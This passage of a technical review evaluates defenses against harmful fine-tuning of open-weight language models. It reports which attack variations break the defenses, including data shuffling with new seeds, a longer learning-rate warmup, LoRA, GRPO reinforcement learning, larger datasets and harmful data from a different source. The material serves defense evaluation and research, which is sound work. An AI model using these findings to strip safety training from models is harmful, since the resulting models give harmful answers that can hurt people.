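| VAA, Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 | The defense held on a weakened model |

CTRAP is meant to make harmful training ruin the model. On Zephyr, the attack lowered capability by about an eighth, well short of the intended collapse. A model that keeps most of its ability and answers harmful requests is still useful to an attacker.

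VAA on Qwen3 came closer to self-destruction, although VAA isn't designed for that. The model's final capability score of 0.255 is about what guessing would give, because most of the questions had four options. Harmfulness therefore probably fell from 0.363 to 0.241 near the end because the model's answers got worse, not because it started refusing again. An attacker could also keep an earlier version of the model from around the peak in harmfulness.

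The clearest exception is VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. However, even before the attack, the defense had lowered Zephyr's capability from 0.664 to 0.425, which would fail the stability condition. The lower capability also makes the harmfulness score harder to interpret, since StrongREJECT rewards useful answers and a weakened model may comply without being much help. VAA did not hold up as well on the other three models.

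The experiment has several limitations. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, with one random seed, so small differences between defenses may be chance. They used one dataset, and every epoch after the first repeated the same examples. They chose the settings of four of the defenses partly by their scores on the same 600 questions, which could make those defended models look somewhat more capable than they are.

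The learning-rate schedule makes the later part of each curve a weaker test than it appears. The rate rose over the first 337 steps, then followed a cosine decay until the end of the run. If it decayed to zero, as is usual, the first epoch accounted for about 54% of the sum of the learning rates over all steps, the second for 39% and the third for only 7%. That sum roughly indicates how far training can move the weights. A curve that levels off in the third epoch may be flat because the attacker's steps had become tiny, so it doesn't show that the defense had reached a stable limit. Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack.

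The early part of the curve has the opposite problem, because a model saved at step 33 had trained only at rates up to about a tenth of the peak. An attacker who planned a short run would reach the full rate sooner, so the curves don't show the least training needed to break a defense. The comparison with undefended models is still fair because they followed the same schedule, but the step numbers would change under a different one.

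The experiment also includes neither TAR nor any defense of RepNoise's type. For RepNoise, the main evidence about longer training is still the two-epoch attack by Rosati and colleagues.

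## Random seeds, optimizers and learning-rate schedules

An attacker can reorder the same training examples, use a different training program or start with a lower learning rate without new data and with hardly any extra computing. If a defense holds against one version of an attack but fails against another that differs only in these ways, its success depended on details the attacker can easily change. Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise and TAR for this problem by attacking the models that the defenses' designers had released, using only the kinds of attack the designers had said they were defending against.

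### Running the same attack again

A training program starts its random-number generator from a number called the seed. Among other things, the seed determines the order of the training examples. Each step's gradient depends on the weights that earlier batches produced, so two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different models.

The original RepNoise code kept the examples in a fixed order and used greedy decoding, so an attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling, changed nothing else, and ran each attack with five seeds. At learning rates of $6 \times 10^{-5}$ and $8 \times 10^{-5}$, the most harmful of the five RepNoise models scored almost the same as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat. The new scores varied widely across seeds. The originally reported scores fell within their range, and Qi and colleagues could reproduce them by turning shuffling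 off again.

They found the same problem in TAR. They took three 1,000-step attacks from the original evaluation and ran each with five random seeds on the second biosecurity checkpoint, which scored about 25% on WMDP before the attack, the same as guessing. In the original evaluation, two of these attacks had recovered nothing and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, the best seed for every attack passed 60%, not far below the original Llama model's score of about 71%.

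Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that TAR's results at 1,000 steps vary with the order of the data. They had missed this because a component of the Hugging Face software they used had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one, so their test attacks presented examples only in orders already used in TAR's training. After correcting this, they repeated a 1,000-step attack five times. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in every run, and then the runs diverged.

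The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, while the version that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to up to 5,000. The narrower claim is consistent with the new seed results, because those attacks ran for 1,000 steps. But the defense is still vulnerable to an attacker who trains for twice as long and tries a few seeds.

In the MIT thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) tested TAR against both full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient methods, the family that includes LoRA. TAR made models harder to tamper with than models without safeguards, but the same attack succeeded from some initializations and failed from others. LoRA introduces another source of randomness, since one of the matrices it adds to each layer usually starts with random values.

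### How many failed attacks are enough

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack breaks a defense in 30% of runs. A researcher who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing the defense hold. The chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 = 1 - 0.168 \approx 0.83,$$

and for ten runs it is 0.97. The attacker needs only one success and can easily find it by asking each resulting model a few harmful questions. At the prices that Rosati and colleagues gave for their largest one-epoch attack, five runs would take a little over two hours and cost about three Canadian dollars.

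By the same formula, a few failures prove little. If an attack's true success rate is $p$, it fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Five failures in five runs rule out only success rates above 45%, with 95% confidence. To rule out rates above 5%, a tester would need 59 failures in a row. Testers are unlikely to do that many runs for every configuration of an attack on a large model, but they should make only modest claims from a single run.

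Averaging over seeds can hide a successful attack, just as averaging over different attacks can. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend repeating attacks with several seeds and reporting the worst result for the defender, who can't control which seeds an attacker uses.

### Replacing the training program

Qi and colleagues also repeated the attacks with a widely used supervised fine-tuning program from Hugging Face instead of the designers' code. Attacks on RepNoise became stronger and more consistent, leaving the defended model as vulnerable as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR generally became more stable too.

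The RepNoise result probably has more to do with how the original code computed the loss than with the program itself. That code trained the model to predict every token in the batch, including the question and the padding added to make short examples as long as the others, so part of each update taught the model things of no use to an attacker. The new version computed the loss only on the answer. Qi and colleagues also switched from greedy decoding to sampling when they tested the attacked models, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one change. However, Rosati and colleagues had found that sampling made little difference to RepNoise's scores, which suggests that the loss mattered more.

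For TAR the comparison is cleaner, because Qi and colleagues kept the original choice of training on all the text except the padding.

They found another flaw in the RepNoise evaluation while examining the code. About 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data used for the defense and the attack. This could have distorted the results, so they built new sets with no overlap, with up to 4,986 harmful examples for the attack and 699 test questions. With the standard program, they again found no significant difference between the models with and without RepNoise, so the overlap doesn't explain why the defense failed.

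### Why a slower start defeats TAR

In one of the original attacks on TAR, the learning rate rose over 30 warmup steps and then stayed at $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warmup to 100 steps and then lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve. They kept the data, optimizer, batch size, number of steps and amount of compute the same.

The original attack gave very different results from seed to seed and sometimes failed. The modified attack recovered most of the model's biosecurity accuracy every time, even with TAR's own training code. A similar schedule also helped the attack on the chemical and cybersecurity questions.

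Qi and colleagues chose this schedule after examining runs in which TAR resisted an attack. In those runs, the attacker's loss spiked within the first few steps, and the gradients were extremely large (gradient explosion). They suspected that the early updates were damaging the model so badly that it couldn't recover its performance. With the longer warmup, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

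The arithmetic of AdamW, the optimizer in these attacks, helps explain why the first steps are so delicate. Leaving out a small correction that shrinks the weights, AdamW changes each weight by

$$-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $\hat m_t$ is a running average of that weight's gradient, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of its square, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. At the first step, the fraction is close to $+1$ or $-1$ for almost every weight, whatever the size of the gradient. Nearly all of the model's eight billion weights therefore move by the full learning rate, in directions that a single batch determines. If the loss is very steep around the released weights, a step of that size can overshoot badly.

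A warmup makes these early steps smaller. With $\eta$ as the full learning rate, the learning rates of the first ten steps add up to $10\eta$ without warmup, a little under $2\eta$ with a 30-step warmup, and about $\eta/2$ with a 100-step warmup. Over all 1,000 steps, they add up to about $500\eta$ for the modified schedule, if the cosine curve ends at zero as usual, and about $985\eta$ for the original. The more successful attack used about half as much total learning rate, so a tester who looked for stronger attacks only by raising the learning rate would have moved away from it.

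TAR's own results also suggest that early damage was part of the protection. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR kept accuracy on hazardous questions low after an attack, accuracy on other subjects was low as well. If the attack had only failed to teach the model biology, its other knowledge should have stayed largely intact. An attack that ruins the model has still failed, so this counts as protection, but it carries the same risk to honest users as a self-destruction defense.

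Tamirisa and colleagues instead see the high loss as the intended result of the training objective, which rewards the defender for keeping entropy high after an attack. In one 1,000-step attack, the model's predictions stayed close to uniform over the vocabulary for about 200 steps, and the attacker's loss never fell below 7. (Uniform guessing over Llama 3's 128,256 tokens gives a loss of about 11.8.)

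The two accounts are compatible. A steep region around the released weights can keep entropy high because an ordinary first step there turns the model's output into noise. Every simulated attack in TAR's knowledge training used AdamW at its full learning rate from the first step, so the training did not select for a defense that would also survive a lower initial learning rate. Qi and colleagues say only that TAR's effectiveness may rely on this instability, but they used the diagnosis to predict which change would break the defense, and that change did break it. A successful prediction is better evidence than an explanation found afterwards.

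### Other optimizers and LoRA

Tamirisa and colleagues varied the optimizer and learning-rate schedule in their own tests. Of their 26 biosecurity attacks, six replaced AdamW with Adadelta, Schedule-Free AdamW or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Nesterov momentum. Another five used a 30-step warmup or a schedule that periodically resets the learning rate to a high value. They report that accuracy, averaged over three seeds per attack, was near random guessing after nearly all 26 attacks.

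Some of these attacks may have been too weak to test the defense well. SGD multiplies the gradient by the learning rate without adjusting for the gradient's size, so it usually needs a much higher learning rate than AdamW to move the weights as far. Here, both optimizers used $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $4 \times 10^{-5}$. An early AdamW step on a model with $N$ weights has a length of about $\eta\sqrt{N}$, or roughly $90{,}000\,\eta$ for eight billion weights. A plain gradient step has a length of $\eta$ times the length of the gradient, so the gradient would need an enormous length, about $90{,}000$, to match that. Momentum adds up past gradients and can lengthen the steps, but typically only about tenfold. The other defenses in the comparison also withstood a small number of the attacks, which suggests that not all 26 were strong.

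TAR was vulnerable to LoRA fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's robustness varied under parameter-efficient fine-tuning and under some learning rates outside the range they had simulated. Qi and colleagues compared two of the original attacks that differed only in whether they trained all the weights or used LoRA. They confirmed that the LoRA attack largely broke TAR and estimated that it needed about 20% less compute than the full-weight attack.

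People commonly use LoRA to fine-tune large models on limited hardware. A threat model that permits fine-tuning but in effect excludes LoRA would leave out one of the first methods an attacker might try.

None of TAR's simulated attacks used LoRA, which may be enough to explain the result. LoRA's initialization could also contribute. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + sBA$, where $A$ and $B$ are small trainable matrices and $s$ is a fixed scale. $B$ usually starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first and the early steps alter it only slightly, much as in a learning-rate warmup. Comparing the first gradients of the two attacks could test this.

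Tamirisa and colleagues expect that adding such attacks to the simulations would fix the weakness, as it did for an earlier attack that switched between harmless and hazardous text. They may be right about LoRA, but this kind of fix only works if the defender thinks of the attack before releasing the weights.

### Chance in the defender's own training

The defender's training also involves a seed and many settings, and RepNoise was extremely sensitive to them. Rosati and colleagues varied the settings one at a time and then ran their strongest main attack, with 10,000 harmful examples at a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$. With their chosen settings, the harmfulness score after the attack was 0.12. Doubling the defense's learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $4 \times 10^{-5}$ raised the score to 0.74, about the same as with no defense. A second epoch of defensive training weakened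 the defense just as much.

One of the weights in the loss, $\beta$, had a similarly narrow useful range. The score was 0.75 at $\beta = 0.0001$, 0.12 at 0.001, 0.38 at 0.01 and 0.65 at 4. Rosati and colleagues describe $\beta$ as the weight on the noise term, which matches their step-by-step algorithm. In the paper's main formula, however, $\beta$ multiplies the gradient-ascent term, so it is unclear from the paper alone which of the two terms is so sensitive to its weight.

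They also trained the defense with three different seeds. The table gives the harmfulness scores after three attacks, with the undefended model for comparison.

| Attack | No defense | Seed 42 (used for the main results) | Seed 7 | Seed 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 \times 10^{-5}$, 1,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| $8 \times 10^{-5}$, 1,000 examples | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| $8 \times 10^{-5}$, 10,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

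Only the model trained with seed 42 survived all three attacks. The paper's text, however, describes the seed 17 model as holding for up to three epochs at $8 \times 10^{-5}$, and as resisting every learning rate in a one-epoch attack with 10,000 examples until its output degenerates. The table shows this model failing at $8 \times 10^{-5}$ with either number of examples. For seed 7, the text reports a failure at $8 \times 10^{-5}$ after one epoch, which matches the table for 10,000 examples but not for 1,000. Swapping the two labels wouldn't resolve the conflict, because both models fail the last attack in the table. Both accounts support the conclusion that the seed can determine whether RepNoise works, but they differ on whether a lucky seed gives a better defense than the published one.

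Rosati and colleagues list this sensitivity as a limitation and say it is why they don't report averages over seeds. They say they picked seed 42 at random and didn't optimize it. But they searched over the other settings, apparently with the same seed, so the chosen settings may work better with that seed than with others.

Variation between training runs is less of a problem for the defender than for someone evaluating the method. A developer can train several defended models, attack them all and release the one that holds up best, but can't choose the attacker's seed. The developer therefore has to compare the models using several attack seeds, then test the selected model with attacks that weren't used to select it. The seed-42 model passed every attack in the main RepNoise tests, but Qi and colleagues still broke it by shuffling the data.

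Settings that work well for one model also don't work as well for another. For Llama-2-13B-Chat and a family of smaller Qwen models, Rosati and colleagues found that RepNoise worked best at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, fifty times the value for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Anyone who applies the defense to a new model with the published settings may therefore be testing a badly tuned version.

### Attacks that use reinforcement learning

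All the attacks so far are supervised, meaning that the attacker supplies harmful answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the attacker supplies only harmful prompts and a way to score answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes $K$ answers with scores $R_1, \dots, R_K$, and answer $i$ receives the weight

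$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean score and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the mean and lowers the probability of the rest.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Buncher*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using similar amounts of compute. After their most harmful supervised attack, the undefended Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 68% of StrongREJECT prompts, but its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 89% to 49%. After reinforcement learning, it gave unsafe answers to 79% of the prompts and its mathematics accuracy stayed at 89%. An attacker who uses reinforcement learning may therefore avoid the loss of ability that often accompanies aggressive supervised training.

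They then used GRPO and three other reinforcement-learning algorithms to attack models defended with RepNoise and CTRAP. The table gives the percentage of StrongREJECT prompts that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered unsafely.

| Attack | Undefended | RepNoise | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| PPO | 72.8 | 72.5 | 76.7 |
| GRPO | 78.6 | 75.4 | 68.7 |
| RLOO | 70.0 | 66.5 | 55.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | 79.9 | 85.0 | 69.7 |

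RepNoise made almost no difference. CTRAP lowered the score by 10 to 14 points against three of the algorithms and not at all against PPO, but even in its best result, more than half of the answers were unsafe. Feng and colleagues tracked the models during training and found that both defenses had stopped working within 50 steps.

CTRAP is meant to make a model collapse when someone trains it to be harmful, but the model did not collapse under the GRPO attack. It correctly answered 53% of hazardous-knowledge questions reworded to express malicious intent, up from 8% before the attack. This is possibly because CTRAP prepares the model for a simulated step of supervised training on harmful answers, while GRPO uses reinforcement learning on answers the model writes itself, which moves the weights in other directions.

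The comparison may be somewhat unfair to both methods because Feng and colleagues used their default settings. This matters especially for RepNoise, which needed very different settings for earlier Qwen models. The main comparison also leaves out Vaccine, Booster and TAR, so the results don't show how they would perform.

Feng and colleagues' own defense, TokenBuncher, trains the model to have very low entropy on harmful prompts. If the model gives almost the same safe answer every time, every $R_i$ is close to $\bar R$ and the attacker's reinforcement learning gets almost no training signal. TokenBuncher also adds random noise to the probabilities of unlikely tokens, so that an attack that raises those probabilities tends to produce gibberish. On the same model and prompts, unsafe answers stayed below 2% after all four attacks. The figure rose to 14% when the attacker trained on prompts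 that hid harmful requests in role-play and invented scenarios, but adding some of these prompts to the defense's training data reduced it to zero. Feng and colleagues also combined TokenBuncher with SEAM's self-destruction training to defend against attackers who begin with a short supervised run before switching to reinforcement learning. In their tests, such an attacker could still make the model about as harmful as an undefended one, but only with a severe loss of mathematical ability.

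## More harmful data and unfamiliar kinds of harm

An attacker can also use more harmful examples, make them a larger share of the dataset, or take them from a different source. A defense that withstands one of these changes may fail against another, and many published tests vary two of them at once.

### The number of harmful examples and their share

Suppose a dataset has $n$ examples, a share $p$ of them harmful, and the provider trains for $E$ epochs in batches of $B$. The number of harmful examples and the number of training steps are then

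$$n_{\text{harmful}} = pn, \qquad T = \frac{En}{B}.$$

Raising either $p$ or $n$ with the other fixed adds harmful examples, but raising $n$ also lengthens the run in proportion. To separate the effect of run length from that of the number of harmful examples, we can compare runs that have the same $pn$.

In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues varied the share of harmful data and the size of the dataset separately, which gives three such pairs. All runs used Booster's default model, film-review task and training settings. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning.

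| Harmful examples | Dataset | Ordinary alignment | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 examples, 10% harmful | 13.6 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 1,000 examples, 5% harmful | 21.9 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 150 | 1,000 examples, 15% harmful | 49.3 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 150 | 1,500 examples, 10% harmful | 63.9 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
| 200 | 1,000 examples, 20% harmful | 61.7 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 25.5 |
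| 200 | 2,000 examples, 10% harmful | 74.0 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 33.6 |

In every pair, the larger dataset did more damage even though its harmful share was lower. The same happened with all four methods when the task was grade-school mathematics. The extra film reviews are unlikely to be the cause, because training on film reviews alone hardly changed the harmfulness score. A more likely cause is the number of training steps, which was 2,000 for the 1,000-example datasets and 4,000 for the 2,000-example dataset. A provider that judged these uploads only by their harmful share would rate the more damaging one in each pair as safer.

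The harmless part of the data also affects how often the model gives harmful answers, in ways that are hard to predict. With 10% harmful data, Liu and colleagues measured 30.9% harmful answers from the ordinarily aligned model when the rest of the data was film reviews and 69.7% when it was mathematics. The Booster paper reported the opposite order, with 33.7% for film reviews and 23.2% for mathematics.

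### Where the advantage shrinks

The next table compares ordinary alignment with each defense as the share of harmful examples rises. Each run used 1,000 examples, and the harmless ones were film reviews. The first number in each cell is for ordinary alignment.

| Harmful share | Vaccine | T-Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 → 42.4 | 1.0 → 0.8 | 1.3 → 1.9 |
| 5% | 52.6 → 42.8 | 14.4 → 4.4 | 21.9 → 4.8 |
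| 10% | 55.2 → 48.2 | 30.9 → 15.0 | 33.7 → 8.3 |
| 20% | 60.0 → 56.6 | 71.9 → 30.3 | 61.7 → 25.5 |
| 40% | Not tested | 79.2 → 48.3 | Not tested |

In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Vaccine's advantage shrinks as the share of harmful data rises, but argue that high shares are less common because a provider's ordinary screening can spot them more easily. That is a reasonable defense for a service that screens uploads, but not for open weights. The provider has to inspect the data itself rather than rely on task accuracy, because the ordinarily aligned model's accuracy on the film-review task stayed between 94.2% and 94.8% at every harmful share.

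T-Vaccine's advantage grew to 41.6 points at a 20% share of harmful data, then fell to 30.9 at 40%. Part of this fall is a ceiling effect. A model that was never safety-aligned gave harmful answers about 80% of the time, so the ordinarily aligned model had almost no safety left to lose at a 40% share, while the T-Vaccine model could still get worse.

T-Vaccine roughly doubled the share of harmful data an attacker needed to make about 30% of the model's answers harmful. The T-Vaccine model gave harmful answers 30.3% of the time when 20% of the data was harmful, while the ordinary model reached 30.9% with 10%. TAR came second in the same tests, with 35.7% harmful answers at a 20% share and 53.7% at 40%.

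Dataset size had a similar effect. In the table below, the Vaccine results are for 5% harmful data and the Booster results are for 10%. Liu and colleagues did not test the effect of dataset size on T-Vaccine.

| Examples | Vaccine paper: ordinary → Vaccine | Booster paper: ordinary → Vaccine | Booster paper: ordinary → Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 49.6 → 41.4 | 13.6 → 4.5 | 13.6 → 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 52.8 → 42.8 | 33.7 → 28.3 | 33.7 → 8.3 |
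| 1,500 | 54.6 → 48.6 | 63.9 → 53.6 | 63.9 → 20.1 |
| 2,000 | 57.6 → 51.4 | 74.0 → 66.7 | 74.0 → 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 61.4 → 55.4 | 75.3 → 73.8 | 75.3 → 50.9 |

Booster's advantage was largest at 1,500 examples, at 43.8 points. But the Booster model with 2,000 examples was about as harmful (33.6%) as the ordinary model with 1,000 (33.7%), so doubling the dataset cancelled the benefit. At 2,500 examples, half of the Booster model's answers were harmful. Huang and colleagues describe this sensitivity to the amount of harmful data as a common weakness of alignment-stage defenses.

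Booster was hardly better than Vaccine on mathematics. Booster averaged 17.4% and Vaccine 18.1% over datasets of 500 to 2,000 examples, compared with 33.5% for ordinary alignment (lower is better).

Some of the smaller differences in these tables may be due to chance. Setting either of Booster's two main parameters, $\lambda$ or $\alpha$, to zero turns it into ordinary alignment, so those runs should match the ordinary model's 33.7%, but they scored 27.0% and 31.8%. If equivalent runs can differ by almost 7 points, Vaccine's 1.5-point advantage at 2,500 examples is not evidence of protection.

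### New categories from the same dataset

In all the sweeps above, the attacker's harmful data came from BeaverTails, as did the defender's. To test RepNoise on unfamiliar harms, Rosati and colleagues left out five of the dataset's 14 categories and attacked with 1,000 examples from one of them at a time.

| Withheld category | Undefended, three learning rates | RepNoise, three learning rates |
|---|---|---|
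| Crime | 0.49, 0.76, 0.77 | 0.08, 0.10, 0.13 |
| Privacy | 0.51, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.05, 0.09, 0.12 |
| Toxic content | 0.40, 0.76, 0.80 | 0.06, 0.10, 0.12 |
| Violence | 0.52, 0.75, 0.74 | 0.09, 0.09, 0.14 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.53, 0.81, 0.76 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.00 |

The learning rates were $3 \times 10^{-5}$, $6 \times 10^{-5}$ and $8 \times 10^{-5}$. The undefended model became very harmful in every category at the two higher rates, so the attacks were strong enough to test a defense. RepNoise resisted all of them, though its scores of zero may reflect broken output.

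Rosati and colleagues also trained RepNoise on 5,000 random BeaverTails examples and attacked with 5,000 others. It scored between 0.08 and 0.12, so the defense doesn't depend on training on the attacker's exact examples.

However, the withheld categories resemble the rest of the dataset. One model, Alpaca-7B, wrote the harmful answers in BeaverTails, and the questions came from a common set of earlier prompts. An answer about theft and an answer about violence may therefore share a lot of phrasing and structure. A defense could learn to block that shared style without learning to block harm in general.

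### Harmful data from another source

To test harmful data from a slightly different source, Rosati and colleagues used HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful questions in 11 categories. The questions resemble those in BeaverTails but are formatted differently, and some fall into categories that BeaverTails lacks, such as malware. HEx-PHI has no answers, so the researchers had the original Llama-2-7B-Chat write refusals and an already attacked version write harmful answers, then checked both sets by hand.

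They then trained a RepNoise model, defended with BeaverTails data, on 100 harmful examples for 25 epochs. The table gives its harmfulness score after each attack.

| Data used for the defense | Source of the 100 attack examples | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.06 |
| BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails plus 230 other HEx-PHI examples | HEx-PHI | 0.01 |

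The successful attack took only about 50 steps with batches of 64, at a learning rate that started at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and then fell. The same defense had withstood 1,250 steps on BeaverTails data at learning rates up to $8 \times 10^{-5}$. Changing the source of the data therefore did more damage than training for 25 times as many steps at a higher learning rate.

The contrast between 0.06 and 0.74 may still exaggerate the effect of the mismatch. An undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat also scored only 0.06 after a similar attack with 100 BeaverTails examples, so that attack may have been too weak to make any model harmful. The HEx-PHI answers may have been more effective training data. Without scores for an undefended model under the two attacks in this experiment, we can't separate these explanations.

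The last row is better evidence that the defender's data matters, since both HEx-PHI attacks used the same 100 examples. Adding 230 examples from the same source to the defender's data lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.01. But Rosati and colleagues trained on these extra examples at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, 15 times the usual rate for this defense, and they don't report whether the model stayed fluent.

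They also tested a much larger change, between answering harmful questions and continuing toxic text. The toxic data came from DecodingTrust, a collection of tests for language models. The scores for the two kinds of attack come from different judges, so we should compare them only within each half of the table.

| Attack data | Defense data | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
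|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | None | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Toxic text | Toxic text | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Toxic text | BeaverTails | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| BeaverTails | None | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| BeaverTails | Toxic text | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

Against the weakest toxic-text attack, the model defended with BeaverTails scored 0.63, worse than the undefended model's 0.40, although it had looked safer before the attack (0.15 compared with 0.24). Each defended score comes from a single model, and RepNoise varies a lot with its random seed, so we can't be sure that a mismatched defense is generally worse than none. At the higher learning rates, the defended model was slightly less harmful than the undefended one, but still far too harmful for the defense to count as protection.

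A defense trained on toxic text did better against BeaverTails attacks. It scored 0.05 at the lowest learning rate, but 0.64 at the highest. The data may not be the only reason for this asymmetry, because Rosati and colleagues also trained the toxic-text defense with different settings, including four epochs instead of one.

In an appendix, Rosati and colleagues say that these results are neither surprising nor a major limitation, since neural networks usually do worse on unfamiliar data. In their limitations section, however, they say that defenders are unlikely to have data that overlaps much with the attacker's, which limits the method's effectiveness. The second assessment seems right for open weights, because an attacker can look for data that the defender didn't use.

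### How many examples the defender needs

RepNoise needed thousands of defense examples, even when they came from the right source. Rosati and colleagues trained it on smaller sets and repeated their six main attacks. The table gives harmfulness scores, with the number of defense examples at the top of each column.

| Attack | Undefended | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
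| $3 \times 10^{-5}$, 1,000 examples | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$, 10,000 examples | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| $6 \times 10^{-5}$, 1,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| $6 \times 10^{-5}$, 10,000 examples | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| $8 \times 10^{-5}$, 1,000 examples | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| $8 \times 10^{-5}$, 10,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

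With 1,000 defense examples, RepNoise gave clear protection only against the weakest attack. With 2,500 it failed only against the strongest, and with 5,000 it withstood that one too. The paper gives one score in the 5,000 column as 0.4, with a single decimal place. If this is a misprint for 0.04, RepNoise withstood all six attacks with 5,000 examples, but if it means 0.40, RepNoise partly failed against an attack it withstood with 2,500.

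The last column is also not quite comparable with the others, because the 10,000-example defense used the attacker's own examples, while the smaller ones used separate examples from the same dataset. Collecting more data takes a lot of work, since RepNoise needs both a harmful and a safe answer to each question.

Booster needed only about 50 harmful examples to work, but with fewer it did worse than ordinary alignment. With 5 examples, the model gave harmful answers to 65.9% of prompts after the default attack, about twice the rate for ordinary alignment. The rate was 54.0% with 20 examples and 5.1% with 50.

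The number of safe answers mattered more for Booster. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues trained it with 500 safe answers instead of the usual 5,000. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, the model's harmfulness score was 67.3%, compared with 33.6% in the main tests.

T-Vaccine's scores ranged from 14.0% to 18.8%, with no clear trend as the number of harmful examples rose from 100 to 600. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger sets make T-Vaccine less accurate at estimating which layers matter, but 300 examples gave a worse result than 600, so the variation may be chance. T-Vaccine uses the harmful examples only to choose layers, which may be why a few are enough.

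### Reruns on newer models and different data

Many later tests of these defenses changed the model but kept BeaverTails as the source of harmful data. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues ran Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, with 10% harmful data and the usual low learning rate.

| Model and task | Ordinary alignment | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
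| Gemma-2-9B, film reviews | 64.3 | 63.6 | 45.0 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, film reviews | 25.5 | 33.9 | 16.8 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 26.4 | 26.2 | 18.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, mathematics | 37.9 | 25.4 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Vaccine and Booster helped in all four tests. RepNoise helped in only one and was worse than ordinary alignment in another, although its settings may not have suited these models. Liu and colleagues also tested newer models. On Gemma-2-2B, T-Vaccine lowered the score from 68.3% to 25.6%. On Qwen2-7B, the ordinarily aligned model scored only 2.6% after the attack, so a defense could barely lower the score further.

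In *Jailbreak to Protect* (May 2026), Ham, Jang and colleagues changed the source of the harmful data as well. They assume that a provider doesn't know where a customer's harmful data will come from. The provider has 5,000 harmful questions from a dataset called LAT, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, while the customer's harmful examples come from BeaverTails and make up as much as 100% of the customer's data.

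Buffer-and-Reinforce keeps the frozen harmful LoRA of Security Vectors and trains a second LoRA on the customer's data. Harmful examples then have little effect on the second LoRA because the first already makes their tokens likely. If the model gives the correct next token probability $q$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw score is $q - 1$, which approaches zero as $q$ approaches 1. After fine-tuning, the provider removes the harmful LoRA and merges in a third one that strengthens refusals.

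The table shows harmful answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, averaged over three seeds. SafeInstruct, included for comparison, mixes safety examples into the customer's data.

| Harmful share | No defense | SafeInstruct | Security Vectors | Buffer-and-Reinforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.0 | 7.9 | 24.3 | 8.7 |
| 10% | 75.2 | 19.6 | 22.1 | 8.1 |
| 30% | 79.1 | 50.5 | 22.8 | 8.7 |
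| 50% | 80.7 | 66.3 | 25.3 | 8.2 |
| 100% | 81.0 | 74.0 | 23.9 | 8.8 |

SafeInstruct worked well when harmful data was rare but gave little protection as the share of harmful data grew. That share hardly affected the results of the two methods that attach a harmful LoRA during training, even though the provider's data came from a different source. The provider still needed enough data to make the model fully compliant. When Ham and colleagues trained the added LoRAs on 100 examples, the final score was 20.8%, compared with 11.0% for 500 examples and 8.4% for 5,000.

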